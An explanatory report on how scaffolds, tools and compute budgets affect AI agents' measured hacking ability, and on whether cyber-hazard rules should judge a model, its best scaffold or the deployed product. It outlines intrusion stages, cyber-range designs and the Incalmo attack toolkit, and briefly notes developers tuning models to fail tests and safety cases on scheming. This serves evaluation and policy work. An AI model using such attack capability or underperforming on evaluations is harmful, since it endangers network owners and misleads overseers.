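# How scaffolding and tool access turn AI hacking skills into end-to-end cyber capability

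## Models, scaffolds and cyber ranges

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. On its own, it can explain how a break-in works or write code that exploits a weakness, but it cannot run that code or see what the code did. Other software has to carry out the commands the model writes and send back the results. Researchers call this software a scaffold, or a harness, and call the model and its scaffold together an agent. Some scaffolds are very short programs, while others keep notes for the model, draw up plans, or pass parts of the work to more copies of the model.

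AI companies and governments test new models for hacking ability and use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Each result comes from a model in a particular set-up. A model that solves isolated exercises may still fail to carry an intrusion through a whole network, and a different scaffold or a larger computing budget can change that outcome. A definition of when an AI system is a cyber hazard therefore has to specify whether it covers the model in a plain, fixed set-up, the model with the best scaffold available, or the product that a given user can access.

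### One cycle of an agent

An agent works in a loop. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a public set of 40 hacking exercises, splits each turn of the loop into three parts: act, execute and update. Suppose the goal is to get into a web server. The model receives a text that states the goal and records what has happened so far. It writes a response containing one command, perhaps to list the files in a folder. The scaffold extracts the command and runs it on a test machine, then adds the output, such as the list of files or an error message, to the text. The model receives the longer text and writes its next command. The loop stops when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

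The model does not change during a run. In each turn it has only its training and the text the scaffold passes to it, so the scaffold's rules for keeping and dropping text matter a good deal. The Cybench agent's memory held the opening instructions and the three latest exchanges. A password found in the first turn would have been gone from memory by the fifth, unless the model had copied it into the running notes that the response format allowed.

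Newer scaffolds keep far more text. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) worked mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they let the text grow to 130,000 tokens, each a word or part of a word. The scaffold then replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model had written. This lets an attempt run much longer than the model's reading limit would otherwise allow, although the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

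### A ladder of set-ups

Scaffolds differ in how much they add to this loop. The table orders the common set-ups from the least surrounding software to the most.

| Set-up | What surrounds the model |
|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing. A person reads the answers and does any work on a computer. |
| Command-line loop | The loop described above, with an ordinary command line. |
| Standard security tools | The same loop on a machine stocked with the programs that security professionals use to scan networks and probe for weaknesses. |
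| Memory and helper agents | Notes or summaries that outlast the model's working text, and other agents that can take over parts of the job. |
| Attack toolkit | Ready-made functions for whole stages of an attack. The model picks a function and other software works out the commands. |

Ghanem (2025) recalls in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that many evaluations in 2023 consisted of graded questions and answers. Testers now tend to run their agents, including the Cybench agent, on Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools, so agents usually get the command line and the tools together. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attack agents, divides the more elaborate designs into five components: the model, perception, memory, planning and tools. It also describes how several agents can share one attack.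 Incalmo, a research system with a planning layer, belongs with the attack toolkits because the model chooses high-level tasks and other components carry them out.

Most tests of "the model" already include a command line, and many also include security tools. McFadyen and colleagues compared models on interactive tasks by giving each one a command line and Python inside the same scaffold. To track progress on short hacking tasks, as in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI uses a simple scaffold and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do, but accepts this to keep results comparable across models. A simple scaffold held constant in this way is a standard set-up.

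The results in a developer's safety report may depend on a lot of software besides the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the Astra model discovered several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI ran Astra in Codex, its agent software for programming, with web access and up to 64 subagents, so the result applies to the model with these tools rather than to the model alone. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because other scaffolds, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

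Switching from one general-purpose scaffold to another can also change a model's score. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of 456 tests when it ran in Codex and 22% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The tests concern physical chores such as packing a lunch box, so the size of the gap may not carry over to hacking.

A scaffold with more features does not guarantee a better score either. Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds with the two strongest models in their study. A fuller terminal and web search improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results but worsened GPT-4o's. Both models are long out of date, but the finding is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of performance.

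### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The oldest practical test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from competitions among human security specialists. The player gets access to a vulnerable system and must exploit one or more weaknesses to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. In one Cybench task, the supplied files revealed a username and password, and a flaw in how the server checked one-time codes let a visitor log in without a valid one. The Cybench tasks cover cryptography, web security, the analysis of compiled programs and other fields. The fastest human team took two minutes to solve the easiest task and nearly 25 hours to solve the hardest.

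Testers like these tasks because a program can grade them by comparing strings, and past competitions provide human solving times. But players publish their solutions online, so a model may have been trained on them. Scoring is also all or nothing by default, so Zhang and colleagues split their tasks into subtasks with separate questions to let an agent earn partial credit.

Ghanem goes further and objects that capture-the-flag tasks are unrealistic. They mostly run on Linux servers, while a company also has Windows machines and other equipment. The networks in these tasks are flat, meaning that every machine can see every other, so a quick scan reveals nearly everything. The tasks seldom contain false leads, and few have realistic monitoring by defenders. Much of real intrusion work is slow searching that competition players would find dull, and Ghanem suspects that many of the bottlenecks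 for AI agents lie there.

Cyber ranges are designed to include what these tasks leave out. They are simulated networks on which an agent can safely attempt a whole attack. AISI built its ranges from virtual machines on its own physical servers, which allows several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and defensive monitoring. Clues can be far from where they are useful. For example, a document on one machine may describe the layout of another part of the network. The agent has to explore, back out of dead ends and remember what it found. In the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for instance, the attacking agent started with a Kali machine and the address of the entry point, but no map of the network or passwords for it.

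An intrusion of this kind passes through recognisable stages. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives a worked example from a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. It follows a ten-step operation pieced together from public reports on APT29, a group that analysts widely attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service:

- Initial access: a victim opens a document that looks harmless and thereby runs the attacker's program. The attacker takes whatever is within easy reach and judges whether the victim merits more effort.
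- Privilege escalation: the attacker gains wider rights on the machine than the victim's own account has.
- Discovery and persistence: the attacker maps the machine and installs ways to return if someone closes the first entrance.
- Credential theft and lateral movement: the attacker steals passwords and uses them to enter a second machine.
- Collection and exfiltration: the attacker gathers files and sends them out through an encrypted channel.

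Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, usually comes before all of this and continues inside the network. Irregular rated the difficulty of each step on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. No step scored above 3.4 (easy), but the operation as a whole scored 5.4 (medium). The overall score is higher partly because it adds up the steps and partly because it includes a separate allowance for planning, which Irregular calls the "glue" of an operation. These scores are expert judgements of difficulty combined by a formula, and they do not measure how any agent performed.

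AISI built its best-known range, The Last Ones, along similar lines. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that AISI built the range because even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test particular skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines.

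Ranges also simplify real attacks. AISI's ranges have generally assumed that the attacker already has a foothold inside the network, because there are many ways to get one and AISI was more interested in what follows. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI has since raised the difficulty. The network in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still broke through in all 12 runs with its safeguards off.

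### The arithmetic of a chain

An agent can do well on single tasks and badly on a range in good part because the success rates of successive steps multiply. Suppose an attack has 32 necessary steps and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9³², or 3.4%, and on average it gets through fewer than nine steps before it fails.

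If the agent can retry each failed step once, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Success per step rises to 99%, and the 32-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99³², or 72.5%, even though the agent is no better at any single attempt. To reach the same figure without retries, it would have to cut its failure rate per step from 10% to 1%.

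| What the agent has | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 90% | 3.4% |
| Half as many failures, still one attempt | 95% | 19% |
| One retry that works half the time | 95% | 19% |
| One retry, but one first failure in ten gets the intruder locked out | 98.1% | 54% |
| One retry as good as the first attempt | 99% | 72.5% |
| Two such retries | 99.9% | 97% |

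The 72.5% figure depends heavily on assuming that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. Often it is less likely to, because whatever caused the first failure is still there. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. These were repeats of whole tasks, many of them in software engineering, rather than retries of a step within an attack, but they suggest that an agent tends to be either able or unable to do a given thing. In the extreme case, where the tenth of steps that fail are ones the agent can never do, retries would not raise the success rate.

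Independence between the steps is also doubtful, and assuming it can instead make the estimate too low. If the agent's success rate per step is 99% on half of all networks and 81% on the other half, the average is still 90%. But the agent now completes 72.5% of the attacks on the easier networks and almost none on the harder ones, or about 36% overall, which is more than ten times the result of multiplying the average across all the steps. Within a single attack, a stolen password can make several later steps easier, while a wrong belief about the network can make them fail. A network may also offer more than one route, so a failed step need not end the attempt.

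Researchers disagree about how well the chain describes real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them necessary, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from their mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, possibly because people were better at correcting their own mistakes.

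Ord has since changed position and now thinks that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Using repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining rate in any model, and in one of METR's two data sets the results for five leading models pointed towards a rising rate. That conclusion needs assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in the newer data set it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The chain is therefore best treated as a baseline for how fast small failures accumulate, since it is unreliable as a forecast for a particular network.

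Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* allows a rough comparison with that baseline. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of attempts at single network-attack tasks and 27% of attempts at multi-stage scenarios. Compounding failures alone could explain that drop, since a model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time has about a 27% chance of completing 21 steps in a row. Compounding can't explain the results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on the single network tasks but 59% on the scenarios. The scenarios must therefore involve some difficulty that the single network tasks don't. The two suites contain different tasks, so the steps in the scenarios may be harder. The need for stealth may also contribute, since Astra scored only 52% on single tasks in evading detection.

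Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the scenario suite, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in order, choose between branches, or repair errors they caused themselves.

For that kind of repair, the agent must notice that a step failed, even if the command finished without an error message. The target must still allow another attempt, with the account open and the service running. The agent must then try something different. On a range without defenders, a failed attempt uses only tokens, but on a monitored network each one also risks discovery. The table shows how quickly that risk reduces the benefit of retrying.

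The ability to recover from failed attempts comes partly from the model, but a scaffold can also supply some of it. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and saw that newer models adapted to mistakes, whereas an early GPT-4 agent had repeated the same unsuccessful action. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. In tests outside computer security, McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold that responded to each unsuccessful answer by inviting the model to refine it or try a substantially different approach. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

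## Three answers to what a hazard definition should judge

Suppose a law treats an AI system as a cyber hazard once it succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a simulated network attack. The invented figures in this table show how the same two models can fall on different sides of that threshold, depending on the set-up.

| Model | Standard set-up | Best attack toolkit | As the public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
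| Older model, free to download | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Newer model, available only through a company's service | 20% | 55% | 2% |

Neither model reaches 40% in the standard set-up, but both do with the toolkit. The public can get that result only from the older model, because anyone can download it and attach the toolkit, while the company that runs the newer model blocks most requests for help with attacks.

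Safety documents can be unclear about which of these columns they cover. Google DeepMind published an argument that its AI was not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in that argument meant only the language model or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

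Each column has supporters, but they are easy to overcount because an organisation may use a method without believing that a law should rest on it. AISI tracks trends in a standard set-up, but it also works on testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, as it describes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. METR (2024) wrote guidelines for testing a model with the best scaffolding available, yet it takes most of its own measurements with two default scaffolds, as its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) explains. Neither organisation proposes its method as a legal definition of a cyber hazard. Explicit claims about what a safety judgement must cover come mainly from academics who favour judging the deployed system.

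### Judging the model in a standard set-up

If testers change the scaffold from one model to the next, they cannot tell how much of an improvement comes from the model. AISI therefore keeps its simple scaffold and its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures progress. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from a little under threefold to almost sixfold. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI uses the trend to help governments prepare.

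The cap on tokens also keeps the test from running out of hard tasks. The longest task in the set takes an expert about 12 hours. Without the cap, the leading models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, forty times the cap, on its cyber ranges, and expects many models would improve further with more. Since the capped test understates what models can do, a law that used it would need to set its threshold well below the skill level that worries lawmakers.

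Irregular, the testing company, gives a similar reason for fixing the conditions of a run. Its *FrontierCyber* points out that when a model finds an unknown flaw in real software, the result depends on the choice of target, the timing, the tools, the operator and luck. Once the flaw is public, nobody can reuse it as a clean test. Irregular therefore brings real software into a controlled environment, where it can test different models under the same conditions.

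A fixed set-up also avoids crediting the model with skill that its tools or its operator supplied. The source of the skill was disputed in the case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to a limited group of organisations because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that small, cheap models that anyone can download and run had recovered much of the same analysis of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, into which people have built security expertise. The analysis comes from AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replies that the small models were told which parts of the code to examine and were given hints and a description of the flaw to look for. Searching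 a large program for the few lines that matter is a big part of the work, so a test that supplies those lines measures a narrower skill.

Developers also have some claim to a test whose terms they know in advance, because they control their model's training and release but not the attack software that strangers will write a year later. With a fixed test, a company can find out before release whether its model exceeds the threshold, and an outside body can repeat the measurement.

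In a test of two models on software tasks, METR found no statistically significant difference between its default scaffolds and commercial products. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with the same model in Codex. ReAct, the simpler of the two defaults, is a bare loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises before each step, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR resampled the results many times to see how often the commercial product came out ahead. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%.

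These were not hacking tests, and they may understate what the products can do, because companies design the products to work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In METR's early figures, Opus 4.5 also seems to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, using the same scaffold for every model would favour one developer over another. METR instead used whichever default scaffold seemed to suit each model, which made the comparison less uniform but fairer to each.

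Industry guidance contains the same tension. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists "relative" assessments, which compare a new model with earlier ones, as a common type of test. It names proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models as features of a valid assessment, but tuning the scaffold to each model improves elicitation and reduces consistency. Evaluators also haven't settled on a standard set-up for agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for AI measurement, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions, including how to design the scaffold, and refers readers to other guidance.

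The most damaging objection to a fixed set-up comes from AISI itself. AISI explains that token caps assume a larger budget would change little. That used to be roughly true, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so more tokens mostly meant higher cost. Since November 2025, the assumption has been breaking down for cyber tasks. For models released over the past year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper slope would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half months. A fixed budget therefore distorts the trend it was meant to help measure. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so any allowance built into the threshold would soon be out of date.

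AISI's remedy is to run every model at several budgets and report a curve of the results instead of a single score. Models can still be compared, and the curve shows whether a score was still rising when the test stopped. A regulator could then hold the scaffold constant and still see the effect of a larger budget. But the curve cannot show what a model would do with tools the testers never gave it.

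### Judging the best scaffolded system available

An attacker has no reason to use the testers' set-up, so one answer is to judge a model by what people can make it do. METR's 2024 guidelines give three reasons for this approach.

- People may retrain, prompt or otherwise modify the model. This can happen if the developer publishes the weights, if someone steals them, or if employees can change the model.
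- Even if nobody can obtain the weights, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. A widely available model will have many users who try many approaches.
- A developer could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while it kept most of the underlying ability. Active efforts to improve its performance make this harder to get away with.

The last of these reasons applies especially to a public, unchanging test, because a developer would know exactly which conditions to prepare for.

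METR accordingly recommends using the best available scaffolding and tools, including at least a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning, and some way to manage long tasks. A tester who has several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best. The target is the ability that people could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of further work, not the best system that anyone could ever build. METR based the guidelines on experience, had not tested them in a full evaluation, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

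The argument is strongest for models with downloadable weights. The developer cannot recall copies, watch how people use them, or add a safeguard later. If someone publishes a better attack scaffold two years after release, every copy becomes more dangerous without any change to the model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which sophisticated harnesses have used more computing power to draw stronger and stronger capabilities from existing models. OpenAI concludes that safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If gains of that size carry over to hacking, a test without elicitation could miss the equivalent of a sizeable improvement in the model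 itself.

"Best available" is an awkward standard for a developer to meet because other people keep building better scaffolds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers a developer who replaces the untrusted people and models in a deployment with test adversaries at least as dangerous as they are. If the test adversaries cannot cause serious harm, the real ones presumably cannot either. This method works while conditions stay the same, but scaffolds may improve radically after release, and no developer can produce a test adversary equivalent to the whole machine-learning research community.

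The reply is to forecast improvements and watch for them. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a developer can test a conservative, fixed deployment and repeat the evaluation as conditions change. This is a reasonable answer for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can restrict access if a later test goes badly. For published weights, a later test can only give a warning, so the developer has to rely almost entirely on the forecast made before release.

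METR's example evaluation protocol builds such a forecast into the decision. The evaluator measures a score, adjusts it for expected improvements, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold. In a hypothetical case, if a model manages four-hour tasks in a test and the evaluator expects a year of outside work on scaffolds to double that, the evaluator compares eight hours with the threshold. The dispute is then about the size of the adjustment rather than the choice of scaffold. The protocol also allows different thresholds for different actions: holding the weights at all, using the model inside the company, deploying it, or building a stronger version. An evaluator considering whether to publish the weights would have to allow for retraining by others.

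A law that judges models by their performance with the best toolkit can still credit a model with what the toolkit does. In the invented table, such a law covers both models, although the toolkit accounts for 45 of the older model's 50 points. Applied strictly, it might cover many weak models that do little more than choose from ready-made attacks. A regulator could address this by measuring how much a new model adds when it replaces an existing one in the same toolkit, which is five points for the newer model in the table.

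This resembles the "marginal risk" test that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend for model releases, which compares the risk from a release with the risk from existing models and other technology. It separates the model's contribution from the toolkit's, but it can let risk accumulate. Eight releases that each add five percentage points would raise the success rate from 50% to 90%, and no single release would look important. A marginal test therefore needs to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, as well as with the previous model.

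### Judging the deployed system

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that neither kind of test can establish whether a model is safe against misuse. They say a safety question has no definite meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their argument depends on what information the model has. For example, an email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. This is ordinary office mail if the attachment is harmless, but part of a phishing attack if it contains malicious software. The model writes the text without access to the attachment, so it can't distinguish the two cases. To prevent phishing at the model level, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails.

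They find the same pattern in biology and disinformation. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist asks also concern ordinary laboratory work, and a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add misleading context afterwards. An attacker can also split a job so that every part the model sees looks innocent. Better training does not solve this problem, because the missing information is outside the model.

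The claim is narrower than the title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions within misuse: some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. They do not regard adversarial testing or safety training as useless. Their recommendations concern where most of the effort should go:

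- Put the main defences where attacks arrive. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites.
- Judge a release by its marginal risk.
- Use adversarial testing as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Finding out whether someone could misuse a model is pointless, they argue, because the answer is always yes.
- Let independent organisations lead that testing.

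Narayanan and Kapoor's early-warning recommendation brings them close to METR. Their example is a system that automates a whole attack, from gathering information on social media to stealing data and hiding the traces. They write that testers may have to build better offensive pipelines, which this report calls scaffolds, to learn whether such a system is possible. They would use the result to prepare defences, whereas under METR's protocol it would also be used to decide what a developer may do with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers will look hard enough, because developers have an incentive not to find out. A company that builds the most powerful attack system it can might discover that people can use its model for hacking and that it has no way to prevent this. It would then have to release the model knowingly or hold it back.

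The essay dates from 2024, and its central example fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent in the middle of an intrusion has far more context than a model asked to write one email. It receives lists of machines, the results of failed logins and the contents of stolen files, and may well recognise an attack from them. But a security professional hired by a company to break into its network produces much the same record, and the commands do not reveal whether the owner gave permission. For agents, then, the missing information is more often who the user is and what they are authorised to do than what they are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that open models add little risk in automated vulnerability detection has held up less well, since it predates the models that now find and exploit unknown flaws.

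Safety engineers who study accidents reach a similar position. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that claims about software safety are meaningless without the context in which the software operates, and suggests that something simpler than general-purpose AI may be the logical choice for many critical uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares AI with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. AI systems keep changing as developers retrain them or give them more tools, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which concerns scores on general safety benchmarks, recommends evaluating the intended model, prompt and scaffold together. Such a test covers more than the model alone, but it leaves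 out the user and the terms of access.

Two AI companies now apply part of this reasoning to hacking. In an April 2026 announcement, OpenAI said that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. OpenAI judges the user to decide how much to allow. Its programme verifies the identity of people who defend computer systems and gives them less restricted versions of its models. Those in the highest tiers can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive. But OpenAI still judges the model to decide how careful to be, and it had classified the ordinary GPT-5.4 as "high" in cyber capability under its safety policy.

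Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes three very different kinds of access to one underlying model. A small group of organisations could use Mythos 5 directly. The general public got Claude Fable 5, a version that blocked cyber work that could serve attack as well as defence. Customers of a third kind of product cannot prompt the model, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. The software runs Mythos 5 in the background to scan code the customer owns, then returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic considers the risk much lower when users can receive only such specific outputs. A test of Mythos 5 alone would give the same result for all three arrangements.

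Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but rejects their slogan. Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so blanket statements in either direction do not help. Since Narayanan and Kapoor admit exceptions themselves, the disagreement is largely about how many there are. Capability is plausibly one exception. Whether a deployment is safe depends on its users, but a model's ability to plan a long intrusion is present in every deployment, and a developer can measure it once.

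A harder objection is that deployments change. A user may find a way around the filters, an employee may leak the weights, or the company may add a tool that nobody considered. In the invented table, the newer model scores 2% for public users only while the company's protections hold. If a thief obtains the weights, the relevant figure becomes 55%. A definition based on the deployed system could therefore classify a very capable model as harmless and remove the reason for guarding it well.

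Defenders of the deployed-system view can answer that their definition of the system is broad enough to cover stolen weights. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) holds that a proper safety claim covers all the foreseen states of a system and its environment. Theft is easy to foresee, so an evaluator would have to ask what a thief could do with the weights and the best tools available, which is METR's question. On this reading, judging the deployed system includes testing the best scaffolded system for every case in which the safeguards fail. This standard is more demanding than checking the finished product, and a company that reports only how well its filters work has not met it.

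Controlling access also has political drawbacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that focusing on keeping out malicious users concentrates power over AI in a few companies and draws attention away from strengthening computer networks. It accepts that restrictions may be part of a solution but calls the current ones excessive. OpenAI's answer is clear criteria and automated identity checks, so that it does not decide case by case who may defend themselves. This makes the decisions less arbitrary, but the company still writes the criteria.

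### Where the answers diverge

The choice would matter less if scaffolds added little, because a model would then perform about as well in a standard set-up as in the best one. METR (2024) found something close to this in an early experiment that ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, few of them in cybersecurity. OpenAI's additional training after the initial stage raised the success rate from 5% to about 30%. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a component that chose the best of eight possible actions raised it to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders cannot easily make a competently trained model much more capable, though it expected substantial room for improvement. The experiment did not test attack toolkits like Incalmo, which are the most worrying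 kind of tool.

The gain may also change as models improve. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that elaborate general-purpose scaffolds do little for newer models on software tasks. If the same held for hacking, a standard set-up would gradually become a good substitute for the best one. However, AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. A hazard definition would therefore need to treat scaffolds and computing budgets separately, because a fixed scaffold could become more acceptable over time while a fixed budget became less so.

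To set the budget, evaluators must decide whose attack to simulate. METR's protocol suggests at least twice what a person would be paid for the same task. The Last Ones involves 20 hours of expert work, so at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the budget would be at least $4,000. METR chose this multiple partly because agents at the time made poor use of larger budgets, which is no longer a safe assumption. It also acknowledged that an AI could be dangerous even if it cost more than a human. A state intelligence service might be willing to pay ten times as much to attack a valuable target, while a novice might not pay even a tenth.

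The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to specify the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable different attackers are, from novices to well-organised groups. AISI likewise treats elicitation skill and access to computing power as varying between attackers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted in 2025 that gaps in capability would come increasingly from restrictions, computing budgets and scaffolds, and less from the core models, as Zvi reports in *AI #132 Part 2*. If he is right, the gap in capability between two people using the same model may be larger than the gain one person gets from moving to the next model.

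Judging the best system also assumes that someone can find it, or something close to it, before release. If a developer's team tries for a month without success, METR regards that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress on agents may later make the same gains easy. This uncertainty is a reason not to rely on any single test at release. It matters less for a company that can withdraw access than for one that has published the weights.

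A rule must also give an authority something to act on, and a named model is the easiest target. *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. The legal publication Lawfare reports that officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month. Axios also reported that security tools built without those models were already rivalling them at finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws. AISLE, for example, had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The government could enforce its restrictions on two companies, but similar capability remained available in other tools.

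Even that much control is missing for models with downloadable weights. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer think powerful hacking tools can be confined to benign users. A rule about deployed systems works only if an operator can check users and stop misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. This would cover companies that rent out access to downloadable models, but a criminal who runs one on a private machine is both the operator and the user. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that monitoring will not be enough and that nobody yet has a good account of who should be liable when an attacker uses a general-purpose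 model to cause harm.

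## How much a planning layer adds to an unchanged model

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured how much an attack toolkit called Incalmo improves a language model's performance without retraining. The model chooses the stages of an attack, and other software works out the commands. In the November 2025 version of the study, Incalmo captured critical machines or data on 37 of 40 simulated networks, while existing attack systems running the same model did so on 3. The January 2025 version used 10 networks and older models but describes some of the experiments more fully, so both versions help show where the improvement came from.

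### The test networks

The researchers built their own benchmark, MHBench, because most hacking tests for language models involve one machine at a time. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), points out that an intruder often cannot reach a network's valuable machines directly and must break into an outer one first.

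MHBench has 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. The researchers designed ten of them by hand, including two based on well-known attacks. One reproduces the layout and weaknesses behind the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Two web servers have the flaw that the real attackers used, and one of them holds a file of login details for 48 databases on a separate network. The attacker's goal is to steal the data from all 48. The second is based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the goal is to gain control of 15 devices that operate physical equipment. The simpler designs include a chain of 25 machines, each holding login details for another machine.

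A program generated the remaining 30 networks. It created two to four subnetworks of 7 to 15 machines, exposed one subnetwork to the outside, and assigned goals to 30% of the machines in the others. It then laid a path from the attacker to each goal and put a known software flaw or a configuration mistake, such as a password in a plain text file, at each step. A separate check confirmed that an attacker could reach every goal. Every network therefore has a deliberate way in, which the builders of AISI's hardest range did not provide.

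Each model had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. The January version counts a trial as a full success when the agent reaches every goal, such as stealing all 48 Equifax databases, and as a partial success when it reaches at least one. It also measures how many intermediate states of a complete attack the agent reached, which gives credit to an agent that got into the network but stole nothing.

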